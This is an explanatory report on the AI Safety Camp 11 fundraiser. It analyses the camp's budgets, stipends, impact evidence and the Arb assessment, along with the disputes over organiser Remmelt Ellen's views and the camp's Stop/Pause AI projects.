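# The AI Safety Camp 11 fundraiser and the question of continuing the camp

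## What is AI Safety Camp, and what did its organisers ask donors to pay for?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is an online, part-time programme in which small teams spend about three months on projects in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many participants are new to the field. The first camp took place in 2018, and the tenth (AISC10) ran from January to April 2025.

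In December 2024, a few weeks before AISC10 began, Remmelt Ellen posted *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* on Manifund, a website where people pledge money to proposals. He asked private donors to pay for the next camp and wrote that the programme could not continue without them. On 23 December, Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) repeated the request in *Funding Case* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site read by many people who work on or fund AI safety. (Ellen posts there under his first name.) The organisers described four possible budgets, from $15,000 to $300,000, the smallest of which did not include a camp.

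### How the camp works

In the autumn before a camp, people who want to lead a project send the organisers a proposal. The organisers called these project leads "research leads" in earlier editions. An organiser comments on each proposal and helps the applicant turn it into a plan covering what the team will do, what it will deliver, and how that would make AI safer. The organisers publish the accepted plans together, and anyone may apply to as many as they like. The leads then read the applications, interview promising applicants and choose their own teams. For AISC10, the whole process ran from September, when proposals were due, to late December.

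Members promise their team at least ten hours a week. An organiser explained under the announcement *AI Safety Camp 10* that members may join only one team because people who had joined two usually ran out of time and dropped one.

*Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (Linsefors, 2025) describes how the camp's first five editions admitted participants before there were any projects. Everyone brainstormed together, and the organisers then sorted people into teams by the ideas they liked. Linsefors called the process "kind of a mess", since some teams consisted of people who only superficially wanted the same thing. From the eighth edition, in 2023, projects were planned before teams were formed. Project leads also took over choosing team members, which had been a huge task for the organisers. That change allows two or three people to run a programme with well over a hundred participants.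 Linsefors thought it was worthwhile, but acknowledged the drawback that most participants no longer have a say in what the projects are.

A project lead's job is to propose a piece of work and see it through. Leads can also teach their team, but they don't have to, and they need not be its most senior member. The camp can therefore take leads who are unknown in the field, and it doesn't have to compete for established researchers' time.

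The organisers screen proposals lightly. Linsefors wrote in a comment on Ellen's Manifund page that any project that meets a minimum standard gets in, and that projects have not had to compete for places. A lead must have a workable plan and an explanation, sensible under plausible assumptions, of how the project could reduce the risk from AI. The organisers are strictest about harm, and they reject projects that would help make AI systems more capable. AI Safety Camp reported on its earlier Manifund page that, for the ninth edition (AISC9), they rejected a third of the proposals that aimed to restrict AI development and a fifth of the others. The organisers were working unpaid that year and admitted that they scrutinised proposals less than they wanted to.

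AISC10 had 32 projects. In *Growing PauseAI*, a team was to write a recruitment strategy for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems. Another team set out to build new tests for sycophancy, the tendency of some language models to tell users what they want to hear. Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* was a theoretical project about when a self-modifying AI system would preserve its safety properties. Two of the Stop/Pause AI projects, which aim to slow, pause or end advanced AI development, still had no lead when applications opened.

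Far more people applied than the teams could take. Ellen counted 405 applications, 65% more than the year before. Linsefors later put the number at 420 and said that the leads had accepted 192, or 46%. Neither explained the difference, but late applications may account for it, as the organisers had told people that a day's delay would hardly matter. On Linsefors's figures, the average team had six members besides its lead.

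Three people organised that edition. Ellen has worked on every camp except the second and coordinates the Stop/Pause AI projects. He previously co-founded EA Netherlands, a national effective altruism group. Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, started the camp and helped to run the first, eighth, ninth and tenth editions. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), joined for AISC10 and took charge of the conceptual and technical projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had also supported earlier camps, had paid for some of his research. Each organiser could accept a project without the others' agreement.

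Linsefors was about to step down but would stay on as an adviser. She said she was tired of running the same event again. Her departure meant AISC11 would start with two organisers unless donors paid for a third.

### The crisis a year earlier

This was the second winter in a row in which the organisers had told donors that the camp might end. Some of the camp's earlier grants had come from money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. According to AI Safety Camp, the organisers then set aside $255,000 in case the exchange's creditors demanded it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Ellen and Linsefors decided to run AISC9 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly advises the donor Jaan Tallinn on grants, but SFF had earmarked that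 money for participants' stipends.

In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, published on 24 January 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) wrote that they had no savings left to do it again and would not run a tenth edition unpaid. AISC9 was already under way, with 130 people working on 26 projects. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had pledged $7,000 on Manifund, all of which the camp stood to lose.

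Everyone who posts a proposal on Manifund sets a minimum amount and a deadline. If pledges reach the minimum in time and Manifund approves the project, the money goes through. If they fall short, donors get their pledges back. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, the page for the following camp, also states this refund condition. In January 2024 the minimum was $28,000, so the organisers needed another $21,000 to keep the $7,000 already pledged. For $28,000 they promised only a minimal camp, in which they would get the leads started and leave the rest to them.

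Donors came forward after Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks at the organisers' request. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Ellen agreed that the money covered only a budget version of AISC10, and said even that would be hard to manage because nobody had paid the organisers for AISC9. In mid-2024 he reported that they had found money for back pay and AISC10 salaries, with some left over for participants from low-income countries.

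When the organisers asked donors for money again in December 2024, the camp had run for a year mostly on small gifts. Ellen listed $65,500 raised on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants from SFF, which are small, quick grants that SFF makes before it decides its main round. SFF had not given the camp a main grant. The total of $103,000 was much less than AISC10 eventually cost, which the organisers later put at $189,000, including $110,000 for three salaries and $76,000 for stipends.

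### Four budgets

The new fundraiser had a minimum of $15,000 and a goal of $300,000.

With $15,000, there would be no official eleventh edition. Ellen and Kralisch would each receive what they called a basic income of $18,000, so they would not need to look for other jobs in 2025. In return, they would start, mentor or coordinate ten projects, either separately or through an informal event for past participants. This was meant to keep them available until grantmakers had more money and full editions could resume.

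With $40,000, the camp would go ahead with 25 projects and pay each organiser $30,500. With $70,000, it could take on a third organiser, who would help Kralisch assess technical proposals and help run events, and it would grow to 35 projects. The full $300,000 would add stipends for participants and raise the number of projects to 40.

The salaries add up only if one includes the $21,000 or more that the organisers expected to have left over from past camps. They mentioned this surplus only under the $40,000 budget, where it brings the total to $61,000, or $30,500 for each of two people. But the smallest budget must include it too, because two salaries of $18,000 come to $36,000, which is the $15,000 request plus $21,000. If the two larger budgets also include the surplus, one can work out the cost per project at each level. The organisers did not publish the figures in the last two columns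 below, which come from adding $21,000 to each request and dividing by the number of projects.

| Raised from donors | What the organisers offered | Projects | Total with surplus | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | No full edition, two organisers kept on | 10 | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| $40,000 | AISC11 with two organisers | 25 | $61,000 | $2,440 |
| $70,000 | AISC11 with a third organiser | 35 | $91,000 | $2,600 |
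| $300,000 | The same, with stipends | 40 | $321,000 | $8,025 |

By this measure, $40,000 was the best value, closely followed by $70,000. But the first row is hard to compare with the others. Ellen and Kralisch were already supporting some projects in their own fields, and ten such projects, without a shared call for applications or a programme, are probably worth less to a newcomer than ten projects in a camp.

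The extra cost of each step is more informative than the averages. Going from $15,000 to $40,000 added 15 projects and an actual camp for $25,000, or about $1,700 a project. The next $30,000 added ten projects at $3,000 each and brought in a third person, which made the camp less dependent on two people staying healthy and willing to continue. The last $230,000 added only five projects, but it would be unfair to treat it as their price because the money was for participants' living costs. Still, anyone who cared mainly about the number of teams had little reason to give once the total reached $70,000.

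The promised project numbers seem realistic. Two organisers had handled 26 projects at AISC9 and three had handled 32 at AISC10, so 25 and 35 are close to what the camp had already managed. The pay looks more doubtful. On the Manifund page for the tenth edition, the organisers put salaries at $7,000 per person per month, and at that rate $30,500 covers a little over four months of one person's work. That matches the "budget version" they described there, in which organisers do the minimum to get a camp started and give the teams no continuous support. AISC10 cost about $113,000 without its stipends, or roughly $3,500 per project. The $70,000 budget offered donors a slightly larger camp for less money, so they should probably have expected the organisers to be stretched.

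A drawback of the low minimum was that donors could end up paying without funding a full camp. The $15,000 would only keep two organisers on. If pledges had stopped at $25,000, for example, all of them would have been collected and there would still have been no full eleventh edition. The minimum did protect donors from paying into a fundraiser that failed, and at least one of them relied on this. A donor posting as Jason wondered why others were not keener, but pledged $500 on Ellen's page because the pledge would count only if others together offered about thirty times as much. The January 2024 threshold had at least been set at the cost of some version of the camp.

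For a while, even $15,000 looked uncertain. Remmelt (2025) renewed the appeal on 21 January 2025 in *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. Donors had pledged about $6,000 by then, and the fundraiser was due to close on 1 February.

### Were the stipends worth paying?

The stipends were modest, at $1,500 for a project lead and $1,000 for a team member for the whole three months. Ellen said they act as a commitment device and let young researchers concentrate on the project without taking on side jobs. The camp offered them only to people who indicated that the money would help their work. Ellen also argued that supporting participants would lighten the load on the organisers, allowing them to go from 35 projects to 40. He did not explain the link. Perhaps people who receive a stipend are less likely to drop out and leave the organisers with a team to repair,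 but he offered no figures on that.

Stipends for 40 leads and 150 team members come to $60,000 and $150,000. With the organisers' 9% administrative fee, the total is $228,900, almost exactly the $230,000 difference between the two largest budgets. (The organisers did not show this calculation; the figure of 150 members is based on their remark that the money would support more than 150 people.) This was a cautious estimate, since it assumes that practically everyone asks for a stipend, which did not happen at AISC10. Paying everyone there who wanted one would have cost at most $142,000 before the fee, by the organisers' count, or about $155,000 with it. Scaled up from 32 projects to 40, that is a little over $190,000.

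On the day Remmelt's January post appeared, John Salter commented that it was tempting to think stipends made up more than 80% of the costs and brought less than 20% of the benefit. He asked whether the organisers could say what the stipends were worth.

Linsefors answered two days later and conceded most of it. She calculated that stipends were 76% of the fully funded budget and agreed that they were "not much more than" 20% of the value. She wrote that they were the least cost-effective part of the camp, which was why they came last in the order of spending. The organisers had budgeted for stipends because they would like to pay them if somebody wanted to fund them. She thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but she would rather put the money for everyone else's stipends towards future camps.

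This is an unusually frank answer from someone raising money. If a quarter of the budget produces nearly four fifths of the value, then a dollar spent on running the camp does roughly ten times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. But the 20% is a guess. Neither Salter nor Linsefors had a comparison of editions with and without stipends, and there is little testimony from participants. Chris Leong, who led a project at AISC10, wrote on the Manifund page that the stipend had eased financial worries and left more attention for the research. Tristan Williams, another former lead, who gave $100, saw "some reasonable doubt that stipends make sense" but thought it obvious that the organisers should be paid.

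The camp would pay stipends in an order that reflected the same priorities. Leads would come first, which at AISC10 meant up to $36,000, followed by team members in low-income countries, at up to $28,000. The remaining members came last and would have cost up to $78,000, which the camp did not have at AISC10. The first $70,000 raised was for organisers' salaries, so Salter's objection did not apply to a small gift. Only donations that took the total past that point would have paid for stipends.

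Donors could, in principle, choose what their money paid for. Linsefors invited anyone who wanted to earmark money for participants in low-income countries, or in any other way, to get in touch. Ellen was more reluctant. When a commenter, gergo, asked whether funders could support technical research and leave out advocacy, Ellen replied that organisers spent more than half their time on communications and logistics that served every team. He thought earmarking stipends by area would be a burden to administer, though he was not entirely against it if it meant that more people got a stipend. He was more concerned that separate funds could create conflict among the organisers. This was a change of tone from the fundraiser for the tenth edition, where the organisers had offered to earmark donations for whatever the donor wanted.

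Donors on Manifund gave $45,115 in the end, enough for the 25-project camp with two organisers but not for the stipend budget.

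## What was the case for continuing, and how good was the evidence?

Ellen told donors on Manifund that the camp was "part incubator and part talent funnel". It helps new teams and projects start, and it brings newcomers into AI safety and towards jobs. He made a separate argument for each role, and a third about what the field would lose if the camp stopped.

The incubator argument starts from uncertainty about which approach to AI safety will work. Some donors also doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time. Because the camp screens projects lightly, it can start work that more selective programmes would turn away. Ellen's examples were new directions in alignment, research on the limits of control, neglected legal regulation and campaigns to slow AI down. A donor who can't tell which of these matters most can support all of them. Linsefors made a similar case in the comments on her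 and Remmelt's January 2024 appeal. She saw a significant chance that the solution to alignment is something nobody has thought of yet, and believed that the way to find it is to let people follow their own ideas. For this to work, the occasional success has to be valuable enough to make up for the many projects that produce nothing useful. The failures also have to be mostly harmless, which some critics doubted.

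The talent funnel argument is more modest. Ellen conceded that many programmes now train newcomers and that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to money for salaries and the management of organisations. But he argued that the field would still need new people, and that the camp could train them cheaply. Linsefors put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant, and guessed that MATS, a selective, full-time mentorship programme, cost around $50,000 per participant. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended the 2021–22 camp, thought MATS had more impact overall, but that the camp was clearly worth continuing because it was so much cheaper.

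Ellen's third argument was about option value, the value of keeping a choice open. She argued that institutions were becoming aware of the risks of AI and might soon create many more jobs, which the camp could help fill if it still existed. If its organisers had moved on to other work, somebody would have to rebuild it from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it going.

He gave no estimate of that higher cost. Under the cheapest budget, donors would give $15,000 to keep two organisers available. If there is an even chance that the field will want the camp back, this is a fair price only if rebuilding would cost at least $30,000 more than resuming. That seems plausible, since finding new people and regaining applicants' trust could take months of paid work. Other people can run the camp, as they did the second time without Ellen or Linsefors, but they took over a programme that had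 not yet lapsed. The argument is fairly good for a small grant but does little to justify a large one.

### Why learning comes before results

The case for continuing assumes that three months in a small team changes what people do afterwards. During the fundraiser, someone told the organisers privately that they had not made clear how this happens. Linsefors answered in January 2025 with *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, which ranks the camp's benefits by importance. She warned that the other organisers might disagree with the ranking.

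She put learning by doing first. Newcomers can find plenty of courses and reading lists, but at some point they have to attempt a project, and many can't take that step alone. She argued that some knowledge comes only from trying. An experienced mentor speeds up learning but can't be essential, or the field could never have started. She also thought that senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than those in a mature field such as physics.

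The second argument for continuing was networking, including forming teams that outlast the camp. Linsefors admitted that moving online had weakened this, because most participants are too busy to meet anyone outside their own team, but they do spend several months learning what a few people are like to work with. The benefit is clearest for project leads, who can find collaborators they would not have known how to reach.

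Linsefors ranked direct outputs third. Three months at ten hours a week is about 130 hours per member, or a little over three full-time weeks, and members of a new team spend some of that time getting to know each other. She therefore expected the lessons and contacts to matter more than the results, and she thought the alumni comments on the fundraiser supported this. She still required every project to aim for real impact, in part because people learn from doing so.

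Testing personal fit came fourth, and she said little about it. One alumnus doubted they were smart enough for AI safety research, joined the sixth camp (AISC6) to try it, and now does such research full time. Finding out that the work doesn't suit you is useful too. A commenter on the January 2024 appeal had learned at the camp that policy research was the wrong choice for them.

### The track record

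Ellen reported that the camp's alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations. He also reported $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp, and named seven papers. *Goal Misgeneralization*, one of the seven, describes AI systems that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. Another describes a way to prevent people from retraining a language model for harmful uses.

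His list of employers has 29 positions labelled as jobs, at least 16 founders, seven internships, four scholarships and a contract, and no obvious combination of these adds up to his figure of 43. A bigger problem is that the figure doesn't measure counterfactual impact. The people on the list were already interested enough in AI safety to apply to the camp, and some would have found these jobs without it. Ellen said that three of the organisations, Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab, came out of conversations at the camp. Alumni helped to found the others, but the camp may have had little to do with it.

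By the organisers' own standards, some of these jobs should count against the camp. They considered positions at OpenAI "net negative" and were seriously concerned about those at other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. The list has one job at OpenAI, a job and two internships at DeepMind, and a contract at Anthropic. Ellen told a prospective donor that alumni going to OpenAI and DeepMind would be a reason not to donate.

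The grants do add up to $1.378 million across 11 projects, but a few projects received most of the money. One AISC8 project received $594,000, or 43% of the total. An AISC7 project called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" received $305,000. Ellen cited the same figure for a project he leads with the researcher Anders Sandberg on whether AGI can be controlled, so the two are probably the same project. Money an organiser raised for his own project is weak evidence of what the camp does for newcomers. Excluding that grant leaves about $1.07 million, more than half of which went to the AISC8 project.

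That project seems to be the one that became AI Standards Lab. Linsefors called the Lab her favourite example of a team that kept working together. The camp's list includes $200,000 from Open Philanthropy for the AISC8 project, which corresponds to a grant the foundation Good Ventures lists for the Lab's work on AI standards and risk management. SFF gave $184,000, and two other funders gave the rest.

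Much of the Lab's work concerns the technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. Once the European Commission approves the standards, companies that follow them will have a clear way to show that their high-risk systems comply with the law. The Lab was still active two years after the camp. In June 2025, its standards expert, Koen Holtman, helped update *Standard Setting*, a public guide to the standards process (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022).

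Ariel Gil, who attended AISC8 and works at the Lab, guessed that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp. Gil also thought the EU standards would have been "a lot weaker". Gil argued that volunteers at the camp can start projects that no funder would yet support, and that grants can follow once there are results. The Lab's funding fits that description well. The claim about the standards is harder to judge because Gil did not say which parts would have been weaker.

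### What former participants said

Several other alumni wrote in support of the camp on Ellen's page. Lucius Bushnaq thought that without AISC6 he would probably have started working in AI safety a year or more later, and might never have done so. His project continued for two more years, first with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. JJ Hepburn estimated that the camp had brought forward full-time work in the field by at least 18 months. Hepburn is not an outsider, having later helped to organise a camp and worked with Linsefors at AI Safety Support.

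Marcel Mir joined AISC9 soon after finishing a law degree. Mir's team worked on a way for AI developers to meet EU rules on disclosing their training data, and submitted it to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. Mir was about to start at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels, and credited the camp with a first chance to work on AI governance, but didn't say what would have happened without it. Jay Bailey, who donated $1,000, described no personal experience. Bailey knew of no better way to turn money into AI safety talent, but said this was "largely based on vibes and not explicit calculation".

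People who are grateful to a programme are more likely to comment on its fundraiser than people who got nothing out of it. Linsefors had heard from one participant who regretted joining and could have learned more by doing something else. Even the sincere estimates are guesses about what the person would have done without the camp. Bushnaq's support deserves extra weight because he gave $5,500 on the eleventh edition's page, after giving €5,000 privately a year earlier.

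In the comments on Remmelt's January 2025 appeal, John Salter questioned the stipends and asked what attendees would have been doing otherwise. Linsefors's reply addressed only the stipends. She had partly answered the other question on Manifund, where she wrote that far more people are interested in AI safety than there are opportunities, so even a mediocre project probably teaches them more than they would learn on their own. That is reasonable for people who had no other programme to join, but less so for those who could have joined one of the many others.

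### The Arb assessment

To get a more systematic answer, the organisers had already paid the research firm Arb $10,000 to assess the camp. Holton and Yagudin (2024), *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, came out on 23 January 2024, a day before the organisers announced that the camp might end. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp. Sam Holton, who had no connection with it, led the investigation, but the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. Ellen agreed that this was reason enough to take the findings "with a grain of salt".

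Arb tried to estimate how many people would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp. It surveyed all past participants, and 24 of them, about a tenth, replied. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, Holton and Yagudin relied more on the careers of 101 participants in AISC4 to AISC6, which ran online between 2020 and 2022. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed course. Holton concluded that the camp turns 5–10% of participants into new researchers and was 70% confident in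 that range.

Arb then divided the camp's proposed annual budgets by the number of new researchers, assuming 100 participants a year.

| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The organisers quoted a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which leaves out the cheapest and most expensive combinations of budget and success rate. The lower number combines a small budget with a low success rate, and the higher one a large budget with a high rate. That would make sense if better-funded camps produced more researchers per participant, but Arb had no data on this. The success rate also rests on only eight cases, so chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If nobody who ignored the survey became a researcher because of the camp,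 the rate falls to 1.6%, and the cost rises to about $37,000 on the small budget and $187,000 on the large one.

Arb compared the camp with Long-Term Future Fund grants to people who wanted to build up their skills. These grants cost about $53,000 for a year. The camp did well in this comparison even though Arb assumed, in the grants' favor, that every grant produces a researcher who would not otherwise have become one. Arb could not find comparable data for MATS.

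Holton and Yagudin had no control group. They judged from participants' earlier careers whether the camp was likely to have made a difference, and they acknowledged that some may not have needed it. Following rejected applicants as well would have been a better test. The editions they studied also came before the 2023 change of format, and one of them, AISC6, was the only edition to rely on mentors.

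The estimate is probably too low in one respect, though, because Arb counted only people who would not have become researchers without the camp. Gil, Hepburn and Bushnaq mostly said that the camp had helped them start sooner. A commenter from MATS, which sees speeding people up as a large part of its own impact, raised this problem. The commenter also thought Arb should have counted the training of project leads, since the field was short of people who can direct research.

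The camp that donors eventually funded looks cheap on Arb's figures. It had about $61,000, and its 25 teams would have around 150 members if they matched AISC10's average size. If 5–10% of them became researchers, the camp would cost $4,000 to $8,000 per new researcher. Even at 1.6%, it would cost about $25,000 per new researcher, less than half the cost of a year's skills grant.

### Are more researchers what the field needs?

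In a comment on the January 2024 appeal, Thomas Kwa doubted that the number of researchers was the right measure. He argued that a few people account for most of the impact. He would rather have estimated the value of the research that recent alumni went on to produce, but did not have time. He was also unimpressed by the organisers' list of papers, because all but two were from 2021 or earlier and neither of the newer ones had appeared at a top conference.

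Linsefors replied that the list covered only work from the camp itself, whereas most of the benefit came from what people learned there and did later. She agreed that heavy tails matter and said a lack of very successful alumni would be "a major strike against AISC". The camp had some, but she was less certain how they would have fared without it. She had asked Arb to interview them for a second report. Ellen added that the organisers had never aimed for publications in prestigious venues. Bushnaq pointed out that the list had only eight papers, so it could hardly show that the camp had got worse.

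Kwa's objection is a good one, and Holton and Yagudin couldn't answer it in Arb's first report because they did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. They did name Bushnaq as the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. If the camp really was pivotal for one researcher like him every few years, that could justify a budget of $61,000. But Bushnaq also wrote a testimonial and donated, and another respondent who called the camp pivotal was Leech, Arb's co-founder. The survey and the testimonials are therefore less independent of each other than they look.

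Estimating how much research these researchers produce soon becomes guesswork. In the comments on the assessment, Arb estimated that $1 million spent on the camp might buy 333 quality-adjusted years of research. A commenter objected that the model Arb was using for comparison discounts future work by 20% a year and gives engineers a tenth of the weight of scientists. Arb then cut its estimate to about 75 years and added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that.

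Holton and Yagudin also questioned whether training more researchers would help much if the field has too little money to pay its researchers, because they would compete for the same grants. Holton still guessed that new researchers were worth more than extra funding for established ones, in part because some would find jobs in government or industry. The MATS commenter thought that training and mentorship were scarcer than money. But Ellen's own pitch listed salary funding as one of the main bottlenecks, which weakens the talent funnel argument.

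Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had the same worry. Near the top of the proposal, Ellen quoted him as calling the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" and saying that if he were to back a talent funnel, he would start there. The quotation is fair but incomplete. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024), he introduced the section on talent funnels by saying he was "widely skeptical" of prioritising them at the time. He saw many good organisations in need of money and no shortage of talented people, except for leaders and managers.

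Mowshowitz looked at the camp as an adviser to SFF. He did not have time to investigate every applicant seriously, and his praise rested largely on what other people had told him, but he listed the camp first in its section and marked his confidence as high. He was also more positive about programmes that place people outside the usual organisations, especially in government, where they would not compete for the same funding. This is close to Ellen's option value argument, though few of the jobs on the camp's list are of that kind.

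A year later, Mowshowitz (2025) repeated his entry on the camp almost word for word in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He was now less sceptical of talent funnels, partly because there might be much more funding by the time newcomers were ready to work. But he worried that such programmes could end up supplying AI companies with researchers who make their systems more capable, and he advised donors to choose programmes that were careful to avoid this.

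## Why did some funders and commenters refuse to support the camp?

Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong and had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, said he did not support it mainly because Remmelt Ellen seemed to him to have "gone off the deep end". He wrote this in a comment on the LessWrong post of Ellen's January 2025 appeal, and said he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. His best guess was that the camp's closing would be "marginally good", and he hoped someone else would then start something similar.

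### Ellen's leadership

In the same comment, Habryka said it was reasonable to want to stop AI. Ellen asked what specifically he objected to, and guessed that it might be Ellen's criticism of generative AI on Twitter, the intensity of his messaging, or his argument that AGI cannot be controlled. Habryka replied that Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments, was confidently wrong, and reacted badly when anyone tried to explain why. He wrote that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback, and that at some point it had to be acceptable to judge him. Ellen thought that people on LessWrong, especially those whom other readers see as authorities, should discuss a disagreement before broadcasting verdicts about someone.

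Ellen argues that making an AI system more capable means adding components, and that the possible interactions between these components and with their surroundings grow faster than the system's ability to detect and correct the effects. Something like natural selection would then act on the effects that escape control, which could build up until they were lethal to people. Much of this argument comes from Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ellen mentioned having tried more than ten times to summarise Landry's arguments.

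The first step is plausible, but a controller only has to catch the dangerous effects of what its parts do. The argument therefore also needs a reason why selection would keep producing dangerous effects that the system can't catch. Ellen said that part needed a longer discussion than most researchers had time for. He said Anders Sandberg and two mathematicians were working at the camp to formalise a simple model of the mismatch, and he was curious how Habryka would respond once the core of the argument was in mathematical form.

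Donors could decide about the camp without settling this. Thomas Kwa had put the concern more usefully a year earlier, in the comments on Ellen and Linsefors's January 2024 appeal. He was 90% sure that the Landry writing Ellen kept sharing was "obvious crankery", and he quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected most scientists to see it that way. Kwa said he did not mean this as an attack on Ellen's character. He worried that Ellen could not tell good research from bad, which would matter in someone who chooses projects.

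Ellen called Christiano's remark somewhat hyperbolic. He pointed out that SFF had given Landry $170,000 and that Sandberg had discussed the argument with Landry for six hours. But he conceded that he should not have shared some of the posts, which were unpolished and did not guide readers well through the reasoning.

Linsefors answered that Ellen's views had little effect on the projects. She told Habryka that each organiser accepts projects independently and that Ellen had not accepted any she would have rejected. Outside the Stop/Pause area, Ellen only handled logistics, and project leads were in charge of their projects once the organisers had accepted them. This largely answers Kwa's concern about the technical projects, which Kralisch would be overseeing at AISC11. It is weaker evidence that Ellen chose good projects, because Linsefors accepted almost anything that met a minimum standard.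 Ellen does not seem to have been more lenient than Linsefors, though. At AISC9 he was responsible for the projects on restricting AI, where the organisers rejected a larger share of proposals than in other areas. They accepted only four projects there, so this amounts to about two rejections.

Habryka also claimed that the camp had got worse. He said many people near it had told him so, and that he had heard three or four conversations in which people were considering the camp but had substantial hesitations about Ellen. For that reason, he would advise people not to take part. He thought almost any informed person he knew would count Ellen among their top three considerations. Readers could not check these claims, because he named no one and did not say which projects had suffered. He called the record of the last few camps negative, but "not purely so", and said he did not hold this view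 with great confidence.

Linsefors said she would be surprised if many people were avoiding the camp because of Ellen. Applications had just risen by 65%, which supports her view. But Habryka was talking about people he knew, and a few dozen well-connected researchers staying away would hardly change the total. Another commenter asked whether these people feared for their reputation or expected Ellen to make the programme a bad experience. The distinction matters because worries about reputation can spread even when nothing is wrong with the programme.

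Bushnaq wrote that the report gave him "serious pause". He said he had heard nothing like it despite being close to the camp, and that he might change his mind about donating if Habryka shared more, publicly or privately. He also agreed with part of the criticism. He had argued with Ellen about Landry's ideas during AISC6 and found them unconvincing, and he thought the word "crank" pointed vaguely in the right direction, though he still liked and respected Ellen. Ellen, disappointed, replied that calling an argument unconvincing is not a counterargument, and that Bushnaq had not examined the reasoning closely enough to use the word.

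Even so, Bushnaq donated again, because Ellen was already posting this kind of material during AISC6, which Bushnaq thought was fantastic. This is probably the best reply to Habryka. If Ellen held much the same views when the camp worked well, those views can't easily explain a later decline. But they could have mattered more from AISC9 on, when Ellen first had his own area of projects. Habryka was also concerned that whoever runs the camp helps to shape the field's culture, and no record of past projects can resolve that concern.

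### The Stop/Pause AI projects

One former participant, who had somewhat enjoyed an earlier edition, could not support the camp because of Ellen's campaigning against AI art and his activism for stopping AI. Habryka approved of these initiatives, but the commenter, who valued technical safety research, thought that promoting them made the camp "a probable net negative".

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, was a milder critic. Chen gave $1,000 on Ellen's page to signal support, then explained why the donation wasn't larger. One reason was the Stop/Pause work. Chen disliked the polarisation it brings and, if forced to choose a side, might well favour getting AGI sooner.

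Ellen first answered that the camp had hosted about five Stop/Pause projects in both 2024 and 2025, and about five times as many others. At AISC10, they made up roughly five of 32 projects, or 16%. The share of a donation supporting this area could be somewhat higher, because Ellen would be one of only two paid organisers under the $40,000 budget. But he said that organisers spend more than half their time on work that serves every team. If so, less than a quarter of the salary money would pay for work on Stop/Pause projects.

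The number of such projects might also grow. Ellen told Chen that, as an organiser, he was most excited by the prospect of more of them in 2026. The organisers wrote on the tenth edition's page that they hoped to go from four to 15, but that edition ended up with about five, so a donor had some reason to doubt that the area would take over the camp.

Ellen argued that slowing AI down gives alignment researchers more time and need not divide people. He was more worried about technical projects that assume large AI systems are easy to make safe, since companies could use the results to make dangerous systems look safe. Linsefors supported all the Stop/Pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the camp's website, so donors could not regard the advocacy as one organiser's private interest. She did not think the field was on track to solve alignment in time but, unlike Ellen, she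 thought technical alignment was also worth attempting.

Peter Barnett, who attended the camp in 2021, had explained more clearly how these projects might do harm. Commenting on the January 2024 appeal, he said that three of the four projects in Ellen's area at AISC9 were about communication, politics or advocacy. He worried that they could make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless", and that newcomers might not realise how unusual the views behind them were in the field. He would have been more comfortable with research, such as a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data. He still thought the camp was probably good overall.

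Ellen replied that he had kept each project narrow. One was journalism about current misuses of generative AI, and another helped creative professionals bring legal claims under existing law. A third would assess possible campaigns to influence the US Congress but not carry them out. He had considered that one borderline and approved it on the condition that the lead recruit people with policy communication experience, which the lead did. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, he says he looks for well-scoped projects that are considerate of other communities' concerns about AI.

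These precautions address much of Barnett's worry, and neither he nor Chen pointed to a camp project that had caused damage. But the harm they feared would be hard to trace to any one project. Careful scoping also would not reassure a donor who thinks that campaigning against AI companies is itself a mistake.

Separating the two kinds of work might have satisfied such donors. A former participant who had founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary suggested that Ellen could run the advocacy as a separate organisation. People who work in government, for example, may find it risky to lead a project at a camp that also hosts campaigns to pause AI. But there was a risk of conflict among the organisers, and Ellen was also uncomfortable with an arrangement that could leave him and Kralisch with different pay. That is understandable in such a small team, but it meant that donors who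 wanted only one half of the programme had to fund both or neither.

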